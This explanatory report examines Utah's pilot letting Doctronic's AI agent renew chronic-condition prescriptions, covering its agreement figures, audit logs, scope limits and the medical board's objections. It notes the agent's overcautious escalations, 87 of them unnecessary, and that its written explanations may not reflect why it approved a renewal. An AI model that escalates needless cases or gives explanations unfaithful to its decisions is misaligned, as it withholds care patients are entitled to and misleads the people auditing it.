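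Doctronic has also claimed a much higher figure, with Fortune reporting its statement that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to the company's proposal to the state, that was the rate of agreement on treatment plans in a study of 500 urgent-care visits. The system's diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of those visits. Neither figure measures how well the system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions.

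When the agent escalated a case, the patient got a telehealth appointment with a person, according to the state's data sheet as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). The state welcomed overcaution in a new system. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Tuning might remove some of the 87 unnecessary escalations in the table, but it could also turn some of the 193 appropriate ones into recommendations. It would also mean that the five-month results came from an older version of the agent.

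### The five questions applied to Utah's records

Doctronic promised to log every decision point and make the log available for review. The agreement also requires integrity checks, but it sets no retention period for the log and doesn't require anyone outside the company to hold a copy or a hash of it. The agreement exempts the agent from a telehealth rule on keeping medical records and giving patients access to them. The state could test whether the log is complete by matching it against pharmacy records, which should be practical because Doctronic must tell pharmacists which renewals came from the AI. The office says it verifies the key figures it receives, and its slides list outside validation of the data among the pilot's improvements.

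The agreement's *scope* limits vary in how exactly a machine can test them:

| Limit | What a machine can settle |
|---|---|
| The drug is on the formulary | Exact, using the list in force on that day |
| The supply is for 30, 60 or 90 days | Exact |
| The agreement is still in force | Exact |
| The dose and schedule match the latest prescription | Exact, if Surescripts has the latest prescription |
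| The patient has had only a "limited number" of renewals since last seeing a clinician | Exact once someone sets a number for each drug |
| The condition is stable and the case isn't clinically complex | Needs judgement |

Even an exact list of drugs can conflict with the principles behind it. The agreement limits the pilot to drugs with "low abuse potential", but the original formulary included a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. A program that checked only the list would have allowed its renewal. The state has also described the pilot as covering chronic conditions, yet the list includes benzonatate, a cough medicine.

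The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) contains a similar conflict that the office does not point out. The office writes that the formulary excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, but it also proposes a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the formulary. The proposal would require a result on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at about day 90. A program could check both conditions, but a clinician would still have to interpret the test result.

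The log should contain the patient's answers, which are useful evidence of why the agent approved a renewal, but the agent's written explanation may not reflect what led the model to approve it. To rerun the decision, an auditor would also need the Surescripts response and the model version. The agreement doesn't mention model versions, even though it allows Doctronic to train the AI on clinical outcomes during the pilot.

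The physician's name on a prescription is poor evidence that a human reviewed the renewal. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but after phase one that physician may have approved only the general protocol. The agreement protects physicians from certain licensing penalties when their only role is to be the named prescriber. An auditor therefore has to find out which phase the drug's group was in on the date of the renewal. In phase one, a physician should have approved the renewal in advance, although the sign-off alone doesn't show how carefully the physician reviewed it.

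The name does show who is accountable, which Doctronic's terms of service had made unclear. The office found that the terms denied liability for medical malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for claims about renewals in the pilot.

The hardest question to answer from these records is whether the renewals were right. According to the office's memo, a pharmacy record lists what a patient collected, while a full medical record may also show falling kidney function, a pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. A stopped prescription can still look active in the pharmacy data. An agent that renewed it would make a serious mistake but pass every exact check in the table.

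### What "no serious incidents reported" can support

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had also rated the risk in cases where its physicians disagreed with the AI agent, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate".

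This is some evidence against frequent and obvious harm. If the agent had been sending patients the wrong drugs, a pharmacist or patient would probably have complained. It is much weaker evidence against harm that develops slowly, which patients may not notice or connect with the renewal. Someone who received a 90-day supply in the first week would only just have finished it.

The agreement requires Doctronic to report the harms it becomes aware of, but not to ask every patient about them. If the company had followed up with 250 patients and found no serious harm, the state could be 95% confident that the rate of serious harm was below about 1.2%. Without follow-up, the state can't infer any such limit from the absence of reports.

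During those three months a physician also had to authorise each renewal, so the safety record reflects the combined work of the agent and the physicians. We can't tell from it what would have happened if the agent had worked alone. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users.

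### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep renewing a drug without being reassessed may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

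The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The directors of the division and the AI office replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed physician was still checking every renewal. They noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and objected that the board hadn't adopted it in a public meeting. The members present at a public meeting on 21 May ratified it unanimously, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

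Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also wrote to the office in May, arguing that renewal isn't a low-risk administrative task because someone often has to judge whether the patient's condition has changed, lab work is overdue or a new drug interacts with the old one. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

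The state's reply is a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension, since a physician checks each case in phase one. But it doesn't settle whether the agent should later renew prescriptions without that check, and the physicians in phase one may be missing the same information as the agent.

The office's memo makes a better argument for the pilot, which is that ordinary renewals also often rest on incomplete information. Busy clinics approve requests from a queue with limited review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense a 30-day emergency refill using only their own records. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need, and that harm won't appear in Doctronic's log. But the office concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, and that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what the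 pilot covers.

The office considered requiring access to a full medical record unless the patient agreed to a telehealth appointment. It decided against this because many patients have no regular doctor, including about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free appointment, and document the reason when they decline. This preserves access to renewals, but the agent has the least information about patients who decline both. Physicians should review those patients' renewals separately.

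### The present phase and the newer pilots

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. The office had started an independent review, which could provide evidence that the company's own figures do not. In the best design, outside physicians would read the full medical records for a random sample of renewals and make their own decision on each before seeing the agent's recommendation.

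The agreement's first term ran until October 2026. Doctronic may request an extension of up to 12 months, but according to the office's FAQ, the office would still have to decide on any continuation. Without an extension, the state's promise not to enforce its rules would have ended with the term, and every later AI renewal would be out of scope, whatever the drug.

Utah has meanwhile approved other companies. Legion Health and August AI have pilots for renewals. Nolla Health's AI is allowed to diagnose mild acne and prescribe certain creams, and Expect Fitness is allowed to assess patients and give them physical therapy exercises. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had joined the state's experiment. The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office to discuss proposals, and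 the office plans to have third parties vet new proposals.

The rules for pilots that diagnose and treat are stricter than those for Doctronic. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. Companies must report severe harm within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case. Outside auditors examine decision logs with patients' identities removed. To leave the first stage, a pilot needs at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI across hundreds of cases, with no missed safety stops.

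Doctronic isn't subject to that threshold, but its results show why the state should define "agreement" before a pilot begins. Its agent would fail with 91% agreement if only the first physician's judgment counted, but pass with 97% if either physician's approval were enough. If both had to approve, it would probably fail by about ten percentage points.
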